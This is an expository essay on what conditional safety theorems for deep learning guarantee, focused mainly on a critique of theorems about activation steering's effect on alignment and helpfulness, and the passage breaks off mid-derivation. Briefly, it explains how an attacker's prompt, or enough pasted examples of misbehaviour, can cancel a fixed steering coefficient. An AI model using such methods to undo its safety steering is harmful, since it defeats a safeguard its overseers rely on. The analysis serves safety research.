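# What conditional guarantees in deep learning safety theory deliver

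## What a conditional guarantee is

A conditional guarantee is a theorem that bounds a harm or failure if certain assumptions hold. It has the form "if A, then the harm is at most b", where A is a list of assumptions and b is either a number or a formula that gives a number once its inputs are measured. Researchers have proved many such theorems about the safety of deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data. Some bound the chance that an attacker can fool an image classifier, and others bound the chance that a language model gives a harmful answer.

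Conditional guarantees are attractive because a theorem can cover every input of some kind at once, including inputs that nobody has tried, as long as its assumptions hold. Nobody writes the behaviour of a neural network line by line, so engineers mostly learn what a network does by trying it, which they can do on only finitely many inputs. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that testing and simulation provide no formal guarantees, and that formal verification does but scales badly to large systems.

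### The if-then form

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, prove a theorem that shows the form very clearly. They study a network, the Predictor, that would estimate the probabilities of statements about the world and leave all acting to separate, auditable software. How likely is training to produce a dangerous one? "Dangerous" has an exact meaning here. The designers name a harmful event in advance, and a Predictor is dangerous if deploying it, behind a filter that withholds risky answers, raises the log-odds of that event (the logarithm of the chance that it happens over the chance that it does not) by more than a threshold they have chosen. The theorem is

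$$\Pr(\text{training yields a dangerous Predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

If randomly initialised networks are grouped into bands by their score on the training objective, $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of dangerous networks in any band. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is an upper limit on the factor by which training multiplies the dangerous fraction in any band. The proof takes a few lines. After training, the dangerous fraction in each band is at most $C_{\text{bad}}$ times what it was before, and so at most $C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$. The overall dangerous fraction is an average over the bands, so it is also at most $C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$.

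As an invented example, if one network in a million is dangerous in the worst band and training multiplies that share by at most 100, the chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in ten thousand. If training can multiply it by a million, the bound is 1, which is true of any probability. The proof is correct in both cases. The paper calls the theorem "algebraic" once the reader grants the cap, and says that neither factor is directly computable in practice.

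The paper gives a sense of scale with the example of a mental-health chatbot that can do severe harm only if the Predictor misjudges 100 safety-critical turns for each of 100 users. If 1% of networks in a band make any given one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all ten thousand is $10^{-20000}$. The paper presents the 1% only as an illustration and notes that the theorem does not assume independence. If one shared flaw produced all the errors, the fraction would be 1%. The theorem does not determine where the true fraction lies between those two figures.

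### Valid proofs and true premises

Logicians call an argument valid when its conclusion must be true if its premises are, and sound when it is valid and its premises are true. A proof establishes validity but not the truth of the premises, which is usually an empirical question for neural networks.

Suppose an engineer calculates that a bridge will carry a 20-tonne lorry if each of its cables can hold 10 tonnes, but one cable has rusted and can hold only 6. The calculation is still correct, and the lorry may get across because the other cables may have strength to spare, but the engineer no longer has a reason to expect it to. Similarly, a false assumption in a safety theorem leaves the conclusion unsupported but not necessarily false. Some critics find a false assumption and wrongly conclude that the system is unsafe. Some defenders cite a year without accidents as evidence that the assumption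 held, even though the system faced only easy conditions. A year in which only light vans crossed the bridge would not show that every cable can hold 10 tonnes.

Guarantees about AI work the same way. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates its bounds on the probability of harm with a committee. Each member holds a theory of the world that fits the data equally well, one unknown member holds the correct theory, and each estimates how likely an action is to do harm. If the committee adopts the highest estimate, the true probability of harm cannot exceed it, because the correct member's estimate is one of those considered. (The actual theorems also weigh how plausible each theory is, and the bounds are not absolute.) This depends on the correct theory being on the committee, which in the mathematics means having a nonzero prior weight.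 If it isn't, the highest estimate may still exceed the true risk, and the action may still be safe, but the theorem doesn't make either likely.

Commenting on the post *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, the machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich suggested renaming the field "provable safety modulo assumptions" and measuring its progress by how much it reduces those assumptions. The post's author liked the suggestion enough to change the title, but they still disagreed about the value of proofs. Dietterich argued that nobody can prove safety in an open world, because that would require a perfect measure of one's own ignorance. The author accepted this as a general claim but replied that narrow guarantees are still worth having. The author's example was code with no known technical exploit, which is an achievement even though it can't stop someone from tricking an employee into revealing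 a password.

### Language models and steering

A language model takes a stretch of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes the standard design. The network is a stack of layers, and at each layer it computes a vector, a long list of numbers, for every position in the text. That vector is the hidden representation; many papers say "activation" instead. After the last layer the network multiplies the final hidden representation $r$ by the unembedding matrix $U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Out comes one score per token, the logit. The softmax function, which *Notes on the Mathematical Structure of GPT LLM Architectures* (2024) writes out, turns the scores $z = Ur$ into probabilities:

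$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Raising the middle score from 1 to 3 increases that token's probability from 24% to 71%. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 5 to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. Shifting the final hidden representation by a vector $\delta$ multiplies the ratio of token $i$'s probability to token $j$'s by $e^{(u_i - u_j)\cdot\delta}$, where $u_i$ is token $i$'s row of $U$. A modest shift in the right direction can therefore make an unlikely answer the most likely one.

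Steering exploits this. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes three steps: pick a concept, compute a vector that captures its direction among the hidden representations, and add that vector at chosen layers while the model generates text. The model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, stay as they were. The vector comes from contrasting examples. In the simplest recipe, someone runs two opposed prompts such as "Love" and "Hate" through the model and subtracts one hidden representation from the other. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) also covers recipes that use many examples. One takes the difference between two averages, and another applies principal component analysis to the differences to extract a single dominant direction. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) gives the averaging version as

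$$v = \frac{1}{n_B}\sum_j b_j - \frac{1}{n_A}\sum_i a_i, \qquad x \leftarrow x + \alpha v.$$

The $a_i$ are hidden representations of prompts that show the behaviour to suppress, the $b_j$ are hidden representations of prompts that show the behaviour to encourage, and $v$ is the steering vector. At run time, the software adds $\alpha v$ to each incoming representation $x$, where the steering coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength.

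Averaging over examples removes variation unrelated to the behaviour, as *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains. Suppose hidden representations had only two numbers, two refusals gave (3, 1) and (2, 3), and two compliant answers gave (1, 2) and (0, 2). Subtracting the first compliant vector from the first refusal vector gives (2, −1), where the −1 is an accident of those two prompts. Subtracting the averages gives (2, 0). The paper also reports the broad empirical observation behind the method, that models encode traits such as sentiment, truthfulness and refusal along approximately linear directions.

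Two complications matter for any theorem about steering. First, the software usually adds the vector at an intermediate layer, so the shift $\delta$ that reaches the unembedding matrix depends on the remaining layers. Second, a vector built to produce refusals also has off-target effects, which are unintended changes in behaviour, such as changes to the scores of answers to questions about chemistry or contract law. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) handles both complications by assumption in two theorems on the benefits and drawbacks of steering.

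### Four kinds of assumption

The assumptions behind safety theorems come in great variety, but nearly all of them concern one of four things.

- The geometry of representations. Wolf and colleagues assume linear separability, meaning that a flat surface (a hyperplane) divides the vectors for wanted answers from those for unwanted ones, with a margin, the smallest gap between the two groups along the separating direction. They also assume local linearity: for small steering coefficients, the change at the last layer grows in proportion to the coefficient.
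- Statistics. A theorem may require that tomorrow's data come from the same source as yesterday's, or that steering shifts the scores of answers to unrelated questions at random, favouring neither right answers nor wrong ones (random off-target noise).
- The attacker's limits. A proof about an image classifier may cover an attacker who changes each pixel by no more than a small fixed amount. Such a statement of what the attacker can do is a threat model.
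- Agreement between the mathematical model and the running program. A proof may use exact real numbers where the computer rounds.

These conditions fail in different ways. Engineers can measure geometry directly on the model they plan to use. An assumption about data can be true at release and false a month later, even if the model hasn't changed. Limits on an attacker are hardly facts about the model, since real attackers can ignore them; *Science of Safe AI* criticizes "narrow and artificial threat models" and contrasts small pixel changes with the rain and fog that cameras encounter. Agreement is partly a matter of software engineering, though it can extend beyond the software. The approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* relies on a world model, a mathematical description of how the AI system affects everything outside it, so its guarantees depend on that description being accurate.

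### Five ways a correct theorem can mislead

The simplest way a conditional guarantee can fail to apply is that one of its assumptions is false. For example, a lift is rated for eight people because the manufacturer allowed 75 kg for each. If eight rugby forwards who each weigh 110 kg get in, the load calculation is still correct, but it doesn't show that the lift can carry them safely.

An assumption can also be true in a narrow range and false beyond it. A kitchen scale works because its spring compresses in proportion to the weight on it, which is true for a bag of flour but not for a seated adult. In steering, the range is a range of coefficients, and *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) cites several reports that steering is fragile and highly sensitive to its strength. An operator who raises the coefficient for more effect may leave the range without noticing.

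A bound can also be vacuous, meaning that it is true but excludes no outcome anyone would worry about. For example, a courier who guarantees delivery within fifty years will very likely keep that promise, but no customer can plan around it. The bound on dangerous Predictors becomes vacuous in this way when $C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$ reaches 1.

Sometimes a guarantee bounds something other than the harm people care about. An alarm company can guarantee that the siren will sound within two seconds of a break-in without guaranteeing that nothing will be stolen. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* originally said that cars following a certain formal set of driving rules, among other rule-abiding cars, "will only have accidents if their sensors are incorrect". After a commenter objected that roads can be slippery and that pedestrians do not follow the formal rules, the author changed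 "have" to "cause". The guarantee now excludes many collisions, such as hitting a child who runs out from behind a parked van. The author defends the narrower claim by arguing that no driver, human or machine, can both get anywhere and be certain of never hitting someone who behaves erratically. That is reasonable as an account of fault, but it does not tell a city how many people will die.

Last, a bound can set a maximum when the user needs a minimum. A salary advertised as "up to £60,000" doesn't tell an applicant the least the job might pay. Similarly, one of the two theorems by Wolf and colleagues sets an upper limit on how often a steered model answers unrelated questions correctly, so a model that steering had made useless would still satisfy it.

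### The order of work

It is best to start judging such a theorem by reading it closely, because three of these faults can be found without an experiment. A reader can see from the statement that a bound is in the wrong direction or concerns the wrong quantity, and often needs only a little arithmetic to see that it is vacuous.

If the theorem holds up, the next step is to test its assumptions. An assumption check is a measurement that could show an assumption to be false for a given model and use. Failing a check is usually more informative than passing one. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues propose checking $R_{\text{shell}}$ by searching for dangerous networks within a narrow band of training scores. Finding many would refute the claim that such networks are rare, but finding none would not prove it, because the search may have missed them.

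The next step is to check that the measurements apply to the deployed system, because they may come from a research copy of a model that the company has since retrained, compressed, or run with a different steering coefficient. It is worth deciding how much the guarantee should add to a safety case only after this check. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Teams that start measuring without first reading the guarantee can spend months on margins for a bound that could not exclude anything.

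## Reading a theorem for what it promises

A company that plans to steer a language model wants to know how much better the model will behave and how much usefulness it will lose. Wolf and colleagues prove one theorem about each. The version of their paper with full proofs has a slightly different title, *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Representation Engineering* (2024), where "representation engineering" is another name for steering. The printed statement of one theorem is wrong by a factor of two, as its proof shows.

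Both theorems concern answers of a single token, such as "Yes" or "B". For behaviour, Wolf and colleagues label every possible answer to a query as aligned or misaligned and define

$$B = P(\text{aligned}) - P(\text{misaligned}),$$

which runs from −1 to +1. A score of −0.5 means that the model gives an aligned answer 25% of the time, and a score of 0.99 means 99.5%. Helpfulness is the probability of the correct answer to a question that has one. $B_0$ and $P_0$ are the values of the two measures without steering.

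### The three assumptions

Again let $u_i$ be token $i$'s row of the unembedding matrix, and let $\delta$ be the shift that steering causes in the final hidden representation. We write the steering coefficient as $r_e$ here because $\alpha$ has another meaning in the second theorem.

Assumption 1 is local linearity:

$$|\delta| = \lambda |r_e|.$$

Wolf and colleagues assume this only for small coefficients, and the constant $\lambda$ can differ from one query to another.

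Assumption 2 is linear separability with a margin $\Delta$:

$$\min_{i\ \text{aligned},\ j\ \text{misaligned}} \ \frac{\delta}{|\delta|}\cdot(u_i - u_j) > \Delta.$$

The theorem assumes that the tokens' rows can be separated along the direction of the shift. A single misaligned token on the wrong side makes this assumption false, however improbable that token is, though a variant of the theorem allows a few exceptions.

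Assumption 3 is random off-target noise. It applies to queries that have nothing to do with the steered behaviour, and only to the $T$ most probable tokens, which together hold a share $1-\epsilon$ of the probability. Ten tokens typically hold about 90%. For these tokens,

$$\frac{\delta}{|\delta|}\cdot u_i \sim D,$$

where $D$ is some continuous distribution with variance $\sigma^2 > 0$. The proof needs slightly more than the formula states. It relies on the correct token being as likely as any other to gain the least, which follows if the draws are independent but not merely from their sharing a distribution.

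The theorem about behaviour uses Assumptions 1 and 2, and the theorem about helpfulness uses 1 and 3.

### A floor under behaviour

Theorem 1, as printed, is

$$B \ge \tanh(\Delta\lambda\, r_e + \operatorname{arctanh} B_0).$$

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to +1, and arctanh is its inverse. At $r_e = 0$ the right-hand side equals $B_0$. As $r_e$ grows, the right-hand side rises, roughly linearly at first unless $B_0$ is close to −1, and then levels off towards +1. It is a lower bound on good behaviour, which is the kind of bound a safety argument needs.

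The proof is easiest to follow through the odds. Let $\rho$ be the probability of a misaligned answer divided by the probability of an aligned one. Without steering it is

$$\rho_0 = \frac{1-B_0}{1+B_0},$$

so a model that starts at −0.5 has odds of 3, or three misaligned answers for every aligned one. Steering multiplies the weight of token $i$ in the softmax by $e^{u_i\cdot\delta}$. Now suppose the worst: every misaligned token gets the largest multiplier that any misaligned token gets, and every aligned token gets the smallest that any aligned token gets. Assumption 2 still makes the aligned multiplier larger by a factor of at least $e^{\Delta|\delta|}$. Therefore

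$$\rho \le \rho_0\, e^{-\Delta|\delta|}.$$

The rest is algebra. Since $B = (1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$, a ceiling on $\rho$ gives a floor under $B$. Rewriting that floor with tanh, and replacing $|\delta|$ with $\lambda r_e$ by Assumption 1, gives

$$B \ge \tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta\lambda}{2}\, r_e + \operatorname{arctanh} B_0\right).$$

The proof in the appendix ends with this formula. The theorem in the main text lacks the 2.

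The printed version is false under the stated assumptions. One counterexample is a vocabulary of one aligned and one misaligned token, with a gap only just above $\Delta$ and steering strong enough that $\Delta|\delta| = 2$. A model that starts with odds of 3 ends with odds of about $3e^{-2} \approx 0.41$, so its behaviour score is about 0.42, but the printed formula guarantees at least 0.90. The formula would be correct if $\Delta$ stood for half the gap between the groups, which is how some textbooks measure a margin, but Assumption 2 defines it as the whole gap. Two of the extensions in the appendices, to neutral answers and to long ones, agree with the formula with $\Delta/2$ in place of $\Delta$.

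The error doesn't change the shape of the curve, but anyone who uses the theorem to choose a coefficient will choose a value half as large as they need.

### How strong the steering has to be

Corollary 1 converts the bound into a recipe. For a prompt whose unsteered behaviour is below some negative number $\gamma$, it promises a score above $1-\epsilon$ for any coefficient

$$r_e > \frac{1}{\Delta\lambda}\bigl(\operatorname{arctanh}(1-\epsilon) - \operatorname{arctanh}\gamma\bigr).$$

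Here $\epsilon$ is the permitted shortfall from a perfect score. For a starting score of −0.5 and a target of 0.99, the bracket comes to 2.65 + 0.55 = 3.2, so the coefficient has to exceed 3.2 divided by $\Delta\lambda$. Wolf and colleagues estimated $\Delta\lambda$ in two ways. Measuring the distance between clusters of aligned and misaligned tokens gave about 0.1 to 0.3 (the main text has 0.4 as the upper end), while fitting a tanh curve to the observed behaviour gave 0.5 to 3.

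| Estimate of $\Delta\lambda$ | Coefficient needed, printed formula | Coefficient needed, formula in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (clusters, low end) | 32 | 64 |
| 0.3 (clusters, high end) | 11 | 21 |
| 0.5 (curve fit, low end) | 6.4 | 13 |
| 3 (curve fit, high end) | 1.1 | 2.1 |

The doubling matters most in the top two rows. A curve fit estimates whatever number multiplies $r_e$. Wolf and colleagues fitted the printed form, so their fitted values already include the missing factor of 2, and the middle column is the better guide to them. The fits therefore correspond to a true $\Delta\lambda$ of 1 to 6, so the two estimates are even further apart than they look.

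Wolf and colleagues expect the loss of helpfulness to become strong at coefficients between 1 and 10. If the cluster measurements are right, a company that wants the guarantee must steer well past the point where Wolf and colleagues expect the model to stop being very useful. If the fitted values are right, the guarantee may require little loss of helpfulness. The two cases differ only in the value of one constant, and the two methods' estimates of it are an order of magnitude apart.

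The condition in Corollary 1 is also reversed. It covers prompts with $B_0$ below $\gamma$, but a lower $B_0$ needs stronger steering, so a coefficient calculated from $\gamma$ is enough only if $B_0$ is at or above $\gamma$. Suppose $\gamma$ is −0.5, a prompt's $B_0$ is −0.9, and $\Delta\lambda$ is 1. Even if the printed Theorem 1 were right, the recommended coefficient of 3.2 would guarantee only 0.94 rather than 0.99. Calculating the coefficient from the true $B_0$, or from a number known to lie below it, would fix this.

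Wolf and colleagues present the corollary as a defence against any adversarial attack, in contrast with their earlier proof that long enough prompts can misalign a model that nobody alters at run time. For each attack, some coefficient suffices, but a company has to fix its coefficient before the attacker chooses a prompt. No single coefficient suffices for all attacks, because the required value depends on the starting score $B_0$, which an attacker can push ever closer to −1. With $\Delta\lambda$ at 0.3, a prompt that moves $B_0$ from −0.5 to −0.9999 raises the required coefficient from 21 to about 51.

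The order of the words affects what a theorem guarantees. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) models steering and examples in the prompt as contributions that add in log-odds. Under this model, an attacker can cancel any fixed amount of steering by pasting in enough examples of a model misbehaving.

### A ceiling on helpfulness

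Theorem 2 concerns questions unrelated to the steered behaviour:

$$P(\text{correct}) \le \frac{P_0}{P_0 + (1-P_0)\,\alpha(1-\epsilon)\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(\lambda\sigma\beta)^2 r_e^2\right)}.$$

The proof starts from an exact expression. Write $X_i$ for the projection of token $i$'s row onto the direction of the shift, $X_c$ for that of the correct token, and $P_i$ for the unsteered probability of wrong answer $i$. Then

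$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{P_0}{P_0 + \sum_i P_i\, e^{|\delta|(X_i - X_c)}}.$$

Wolf and colleagues then shrink the denominator in several steps, each of which raises the upper bound. They drop the wrong answers outside the top $T$ tokens and sort the rest into two groups, according to whether they gain or lose probability relative to the correct answer. They use Jensen's inequality (an average of exponentials is at least the exponential of the average) to replace each group with one answer that has the group's average shift. Finally, they replace the probability of the larger group with that of the smaller, and the exponentials with a simpler expression in the square of the shift.

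This sorting defines the two new constants. The first, $\alpha$, is the smaller group's share of the wrong-answer probability and is at most 0.5. The second, $\beta$, is the smaller of the two average shifts, in units of $\sigma$. Both depend on the question.

Suppose the model answers correctly 60% of the time without steering, $\alpha$ is 0.5, $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and $\lambda\sigma\beta$ is 0.4. At a coefficient of 2.5, the last bracket is 1.5 and the ceiling is 0.6/0.87, or about 69%, which is higher than the model's score without steering.

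With no steering, the theorem's upper bound on helpfulness is 77%, which is 17 points above the model's unsteered helpfulness of 60%. The bound falls to 60% only at a steering coefficient of 3.9, so below that the theorem does not imply any loss of helpfulness. It never implies that the loss is small, because an upper bound on helpfulness gives only a minimum for the loss.

Wolf and colleagues conclude from the two theorems that a little steering should improve alignment a lot while reducing helpfulness only slightly. They reason that alignment rises linearly with the steering coefficient while helpfulness falls quadratically, and near zero a number's square is much smaller than the number itself. The gain in alignment follows from Theorem 1, which gives a lower bound. Showing that the loss of helpfulness is small would also require a lower bound on helpfulness, which Theorem 2 does not provide.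 They acknowledge that Theorem 2 gives an upper bound and cite their experiments as evidence for the quadratic decline, so the conclusion depends on those experiments.

The theorem's ceiling is restrictive at high coefficients. With the same constants, it is about 8% at a coefficient of 21 and about 1% at 64, which are the coefficients that the corrected corollary requires under the cluster estimates. These percentages are only illustrative, because the constants come from different models and behaviours. On these numbers, the theorems can guarantee good behaviour only at coefficients where they also guarantee that the model is useless for most unrelated questions.

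"Most" is there because the ceiling holds with probability $1 - 2/T$. The sorting requires at least one wrong answer in each group, so the argument fails if the correct token gains more than every other token or less than every other token. Each of these events has probability $1/T$ under Assumption 3. The ceiling therefore holds with probability 0.8 for ten tokens and 0.5 for the four options of a multiple-choice test. The shift is not random for a given model and vector, so in practice these probabilities are roughly the fractions of questions that the ceiling covers.

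In one of the two excluded cases, steering helps because the correct token gains most and its probability approaches 1. Wolf and colleagues use this to derive Corollary 2, which states that average accuracy on questions with $N$ options falls to at most $1/N$ as steering grows. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) gives a more mechanical reason to expect the same score. Transformers rescale their hidden representations, so under extreme steering the added vector dominates everything else and the output no longer depends on the prompt. The model then gets a quarter of a four-option test right if the correct letters are evenly spread.

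An average can also stay nearly flat while results on single questions change a lot. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering a two-option question correctly, and steering raises or lowers the correct answer's score, relative to the wrong one, by 1 with equal chance. The probability of a correct answer becomes 80% or 36%, which averages to 58%, a loss of 2 points. With half the shift, the outcomes are 71% and 48%, and the average loss is about 0.6 points. The average loss shrinks roughly with the square of the shift, while the changes on single questions shrink only in proportion to it. A company can therefore see a flat average on its benchmark while a large share of its users' questions flip from right to wrong, and others from wrong to right.

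### What the experiments support

Wolf and colleagues tested both curves on two open-weight models from Meta, Llama 2 13B and the smaller, newer Llama 3.1 8B. They used two versions of each model, one with only general training and one also trained to be a safe chat assistant. They steered the plain models towards harmlessness and away from racism, and the chat models the opposite way. They made each steering vector from 128 contrasting pairs of prompts. They gave the models 100 harmful instructions and 100 racist statements and recorded how often each model complied or agreed.

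The scores followed S-shaped curves, and a steering coefficient of 2.5 was enough to change their sign in all the Llama 2 tests. With the same vectors applied, the models then answered questions on international law, medical genetics and high-school computer science from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams. The probability of the correct answer peaked near zero steering and fell roughly as a parabola on both sides, though the drop at 2.5 was still modest. Code generation performance on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, also peaked near zero steering.

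This is decent evidence that moderate steering worked on these models. It is much weaker evidence for the theorem, which guarantees very little at the coefficient that worked. For a model that starts at −0.5 and is steered at 2.5, with $\Delta\lambda$ set to 0.4, the most generous value from the cluster measurements, the corrected floor is −0.05. The theorem therefore still allows the model to misbehave more often than not. (The printed formula gives +0.42, so the missing 2 changes whether the guarantee appears to cover the setting the researchers used.) The models behaved much better in the experiment than the floor required, which is consistent with a lower bound but means that the reason to trust a coefficient of 2.5 is the experiment.

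It is also doubtful that $\Delta\lambda$ can be read off the steepness of the fitted S-shaped curve. For the harmful instructions, Wolf and colleagues had the model always choose its most probable token, so on a single instruction it refuses at one coefficient and complies at the next. They explain in an appendix that the smooth curve appears only when they average 100 instructions that switch at different coefficients. The steepness therefore depends on both the margin and how widely the instructions differed at the start.

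Bigelow and colleagues tested the shape more cleanly. They asked Llama 3.1 8B yes-or-no questions about whether it would say things typical of a persona, such as a psychopath or a narcissist, and recorded the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" directly. If steering adds a fixed amount to the log-odds for each unit of the coefficient, the probability must follow an S-curve. The algebra is the same as in Theorem 1, with an equals sign in place of the inequality. The model they fitted also had a term for examples in the prompt. Its predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting correlated with the measured probabilities at 0.98, averaged over five such personas.

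Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Steering Works* that the log-odds of the favoured answer in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B rose linearly only at small steering coefficients. At larger coefficients the curve bent and then flattened. Their measure of coherent, on-task output was highest near zero steering. Theorem 1 guarantees a score arbitrarily close to +1, but only if Assumption 1 holds at large coefficients, where Wolf and colleagues do not claim that it does.

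Taimeskhanov and colleagues have a sharper result than Theorem 2 on the loss of quality. They study a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly, and measure quality by cross-entropy, the average negative log probability the model gives to the token that actually came next. Near zero steering, the increase in cross-entropy equals a constant times the square of the coefficient, plus a remainder that becomes negligible as the coefficient approaches zero. The constant is half the average variance of a quantity that can be calculated from the training data. Because the result is an equality, it bounds the damage from both above and below, at least in the limit of very weak steering. But it doesn't give the size of the remainder, so it can't guarantee how much damage a particular coefficient, such as 2.5, will do. On a million tokens of web text, eleven real language models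 showed the predicted U-shape around zero and a plateau at large coefficients.

### Getting a floor under helpfulness

One extra assumption would turn the exact expression behind Theorem 2 into a floor. Suppose that no wrong answer gains more than $m$ in score on the correct one for each unit of the coefficient. Then the sum in the denominator cannot exceed $(1-P_0)e^{m r_e}$, and

$$P(\text{correct}) \ge \frac{P_0}{P_0 + (1-P_0)\,e^{m r_e}}.$$

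For a model that starts at 60%, with $m$ at 0.5 and a coefficient of 2.5, this guarantees at least 30%. The bound is weak, but it is in the useful direction, and a team could measure $m$ on its own questions. It is so low because it has to allow for every wrong answer gaining the maximum at once.

The practical alternative is to measure the loss and set a limit on it. Raj (2026) did this in *How Far Can You Steer?* for four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, steering each behaviour up and down. For each of the 56 combinations, Raj looked for the coefficient that changed behaviour most while keeping the drop in accuracy on three benchmarks within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. A coefficient passed only if the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy stayed within that limit. Raj then kept the coefficient fixed and repeated the measurements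 on new questions.

With a budget of 1 point, 32 of the 56 combinations allowed no steering, and only 9 of the other 24 held up on the fresh questions for both behaviour and accuracy. With 3 points, 40 of 55 held up, and with 5 points, 43 of 56 did. Raj notes that some failures at 1 point may come from wide confidence intervals rather than real damage. Still, the results do not suggest that the regime near zero, where steering does little damage, is always available. Averaged over all the selected settings, steering raised the probability of the intended answer by about 12 points, far from the 0.99 in the worked example.

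A measured floor covers only the tasks on which it was measured. Under the settings chosen with the 3-point budget, accuracy fell by an average of 10 points on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems that Raj had not used to choose the settings. The tests were small, and only 14 of the 56 drops were clear individually.

### What changes when answers are longer

Both theorems cover single-token answers, but few people deploy a chatbot to produce those. Wolf and colleagues extend the theorems to longer answers in an appendix, but the extensions require much more demanding assumptions.

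For behaviour, they suppose that an answer has at most $N$ tokens and that the assumptions of Theorem 1 hold at every step of writing it. An answer counts as aligned only if every token in it does. Each step may then fail with probability at most $\epsilon/N$, so that all the steps together fail with probability at most $\epsilon$. The behaviour score exceeds $1-2\epsilon$ if

$$r_e > \frac{1}{\Delta\lambda}\left(\ln\frac{N}{\epsilon} + \ln\frac{1-B_0}{1+B_0}\right).$$

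With $N = 1$, a start of −0.5, a target of 0.99 and $\Delta\lambda = 0.3$, the formula gives 21, which confirms the halved form of Theorem 1. An answer of 200 tokens needs 39, since the requirement in the formula grows only logarithmically with length.

The condition "at every step" is harder to meet, because after each partial answer steering has to separate every aligned next token from every misaligned one with the same margin. It is unclear what "aligned" and "misaligned" would mean for a token in the middle of a sentence. Instructions for making a poison consist largely of words such as "the", "add" and "minutes", which are also common in soup recipes. The version of Theorem 1 with a neutral category does not solve this problem, because it requires steering to separate aligned tokens from neutral ones as well.

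The proof also has a gap, because it assumes that the starting behaviour at each step is no worse than that of the whole answer. This is reasonable on average but can fail after a particular opening. A model that has already written "Sure, here is how" may be far more likely to continue badly than one would expect from the overall score. A safe version of the proof would have to assume the worst opening the steered model might produce.

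For helpfulness, the ceiling has to hold at each of the $N$ steps, and the chances of failure add up, so the combined bound holds with probability at least $1 - 2N/T$. With ten candidate tokens ($T = 10$), that is 0.8 for a one-token answer, 0.6 for two tokens and zero for five. For longer answers the formula gives a negative number, so the bound is vacuous. Taking $T$ to be 100 would raise the probability to 0.9 for five tokens, but this requires assuming that the noise is random over a hundred candidates instead of ten. Wolf and colleagues mention as a fallback that a whole answer cannot be more probable than any one of its tokens, so the one-token ceiling also applies to the sequence, though it is looser. HumanEval solutions take many more than five tokens, so the parabola that they observed there is an experimental finding that the multi-step bound does not explain.

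Raj tested whether control over short answers carries over to long ones, using 24 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviours and a language model to score the answers from 0 to 4. Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) followed the steering in both directions. Steering against refusal lowered its average score from 2.62 to 2.25, but steering towards it also lowered the score slightly, to 2.51. Hallucination scores rose with steering in either direction. In 12 of 288 sets of matched answers, all from Llama 3.1 8B, at least one answer was still unfinished after 4,096 tokens, a failure that cannot occur in a test where the model only picks a letter.

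## Checking linear separability

Theorem 1 depends on Assumption 2, which requires the lowest aligned token to be more than $\Delta$ above the highest misaligned one along the direction of the steering shift. Separation along another direction doesn't help, because steering produces only one shift per query. That shift differs from query to query, so a proper check has to find the aligned and misaligned tokens with the smallest gap for each query.

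### A gap between averages is not a margin

Suppose a model can give three good answers, at 3, 2 and −0.5 along the steering direction, and three bad ones, at 0, 0.2 and 1. The good answers average 1.5 and the bad ones 0.4, so the groups seem well separated, with a gap of 1.1. But the worst pair, the good answer at −0.5 and the bad one at 1, has a gap of −1.5.

Now suppose those two answers hold most of the probability. Without steering, the model gives the good one 52%, the bad one 44% and each of the other four 1%, so it answers well 54% of the time. With a margin of 1.1, the theorem would predict that a shift of length 1 raises this to at least 78%. It actually falls to 33%, because the shift favours the common bad answer over the common good one. A shift of length 3 would raise it to 91%, because the good answer at 3 is then the most likely. The theorem's conclusion can therefore hold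 at high coefficients even though its assumption is false, but steering with a low coefficient would have made the model worse.

### The check in the steering paper

Wolf and colleagues test Assumption 2 in an appendix, using Llama 2 13B, its chat version, and three harmful instructions for each. They find that the distance between the centres of the "good" and "bad" groups of tokens grows with the steering coefficient. The slope of a straight line beneath this curve gives the lower of their two estimates of $\Delta\lambda$, about 0.1 to 0.3. They acknowledge that this uses the mean gap between good and bad tokens, while the assumption uses the minimum gap between any pair. The minimum cannot exceed the mean, so the true margin is at most this large and may be negative.

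The labels are a bigger problem. The "good" and "bad" tokens were the model's 40 most probable tokens with steering and its 40 most probable without it, on the grounds that the model is aligned in one state and misaligned in the other. But a token enters the steered list largely because steering raised its score, and the rise in scores is what the check measures. Let $z_i$ be token $i$'s score without steering, $s_i$ the change that steering causes, $S$ the steered list and $T$ the unsteered one. By the definition of a top-40 list,

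$$\sum_{S}(z_i+s_i)\ \ge\ \sum_{T}(z_i+s_i) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{T}z_i\ \ge\ \sum_{S}z_i.$$

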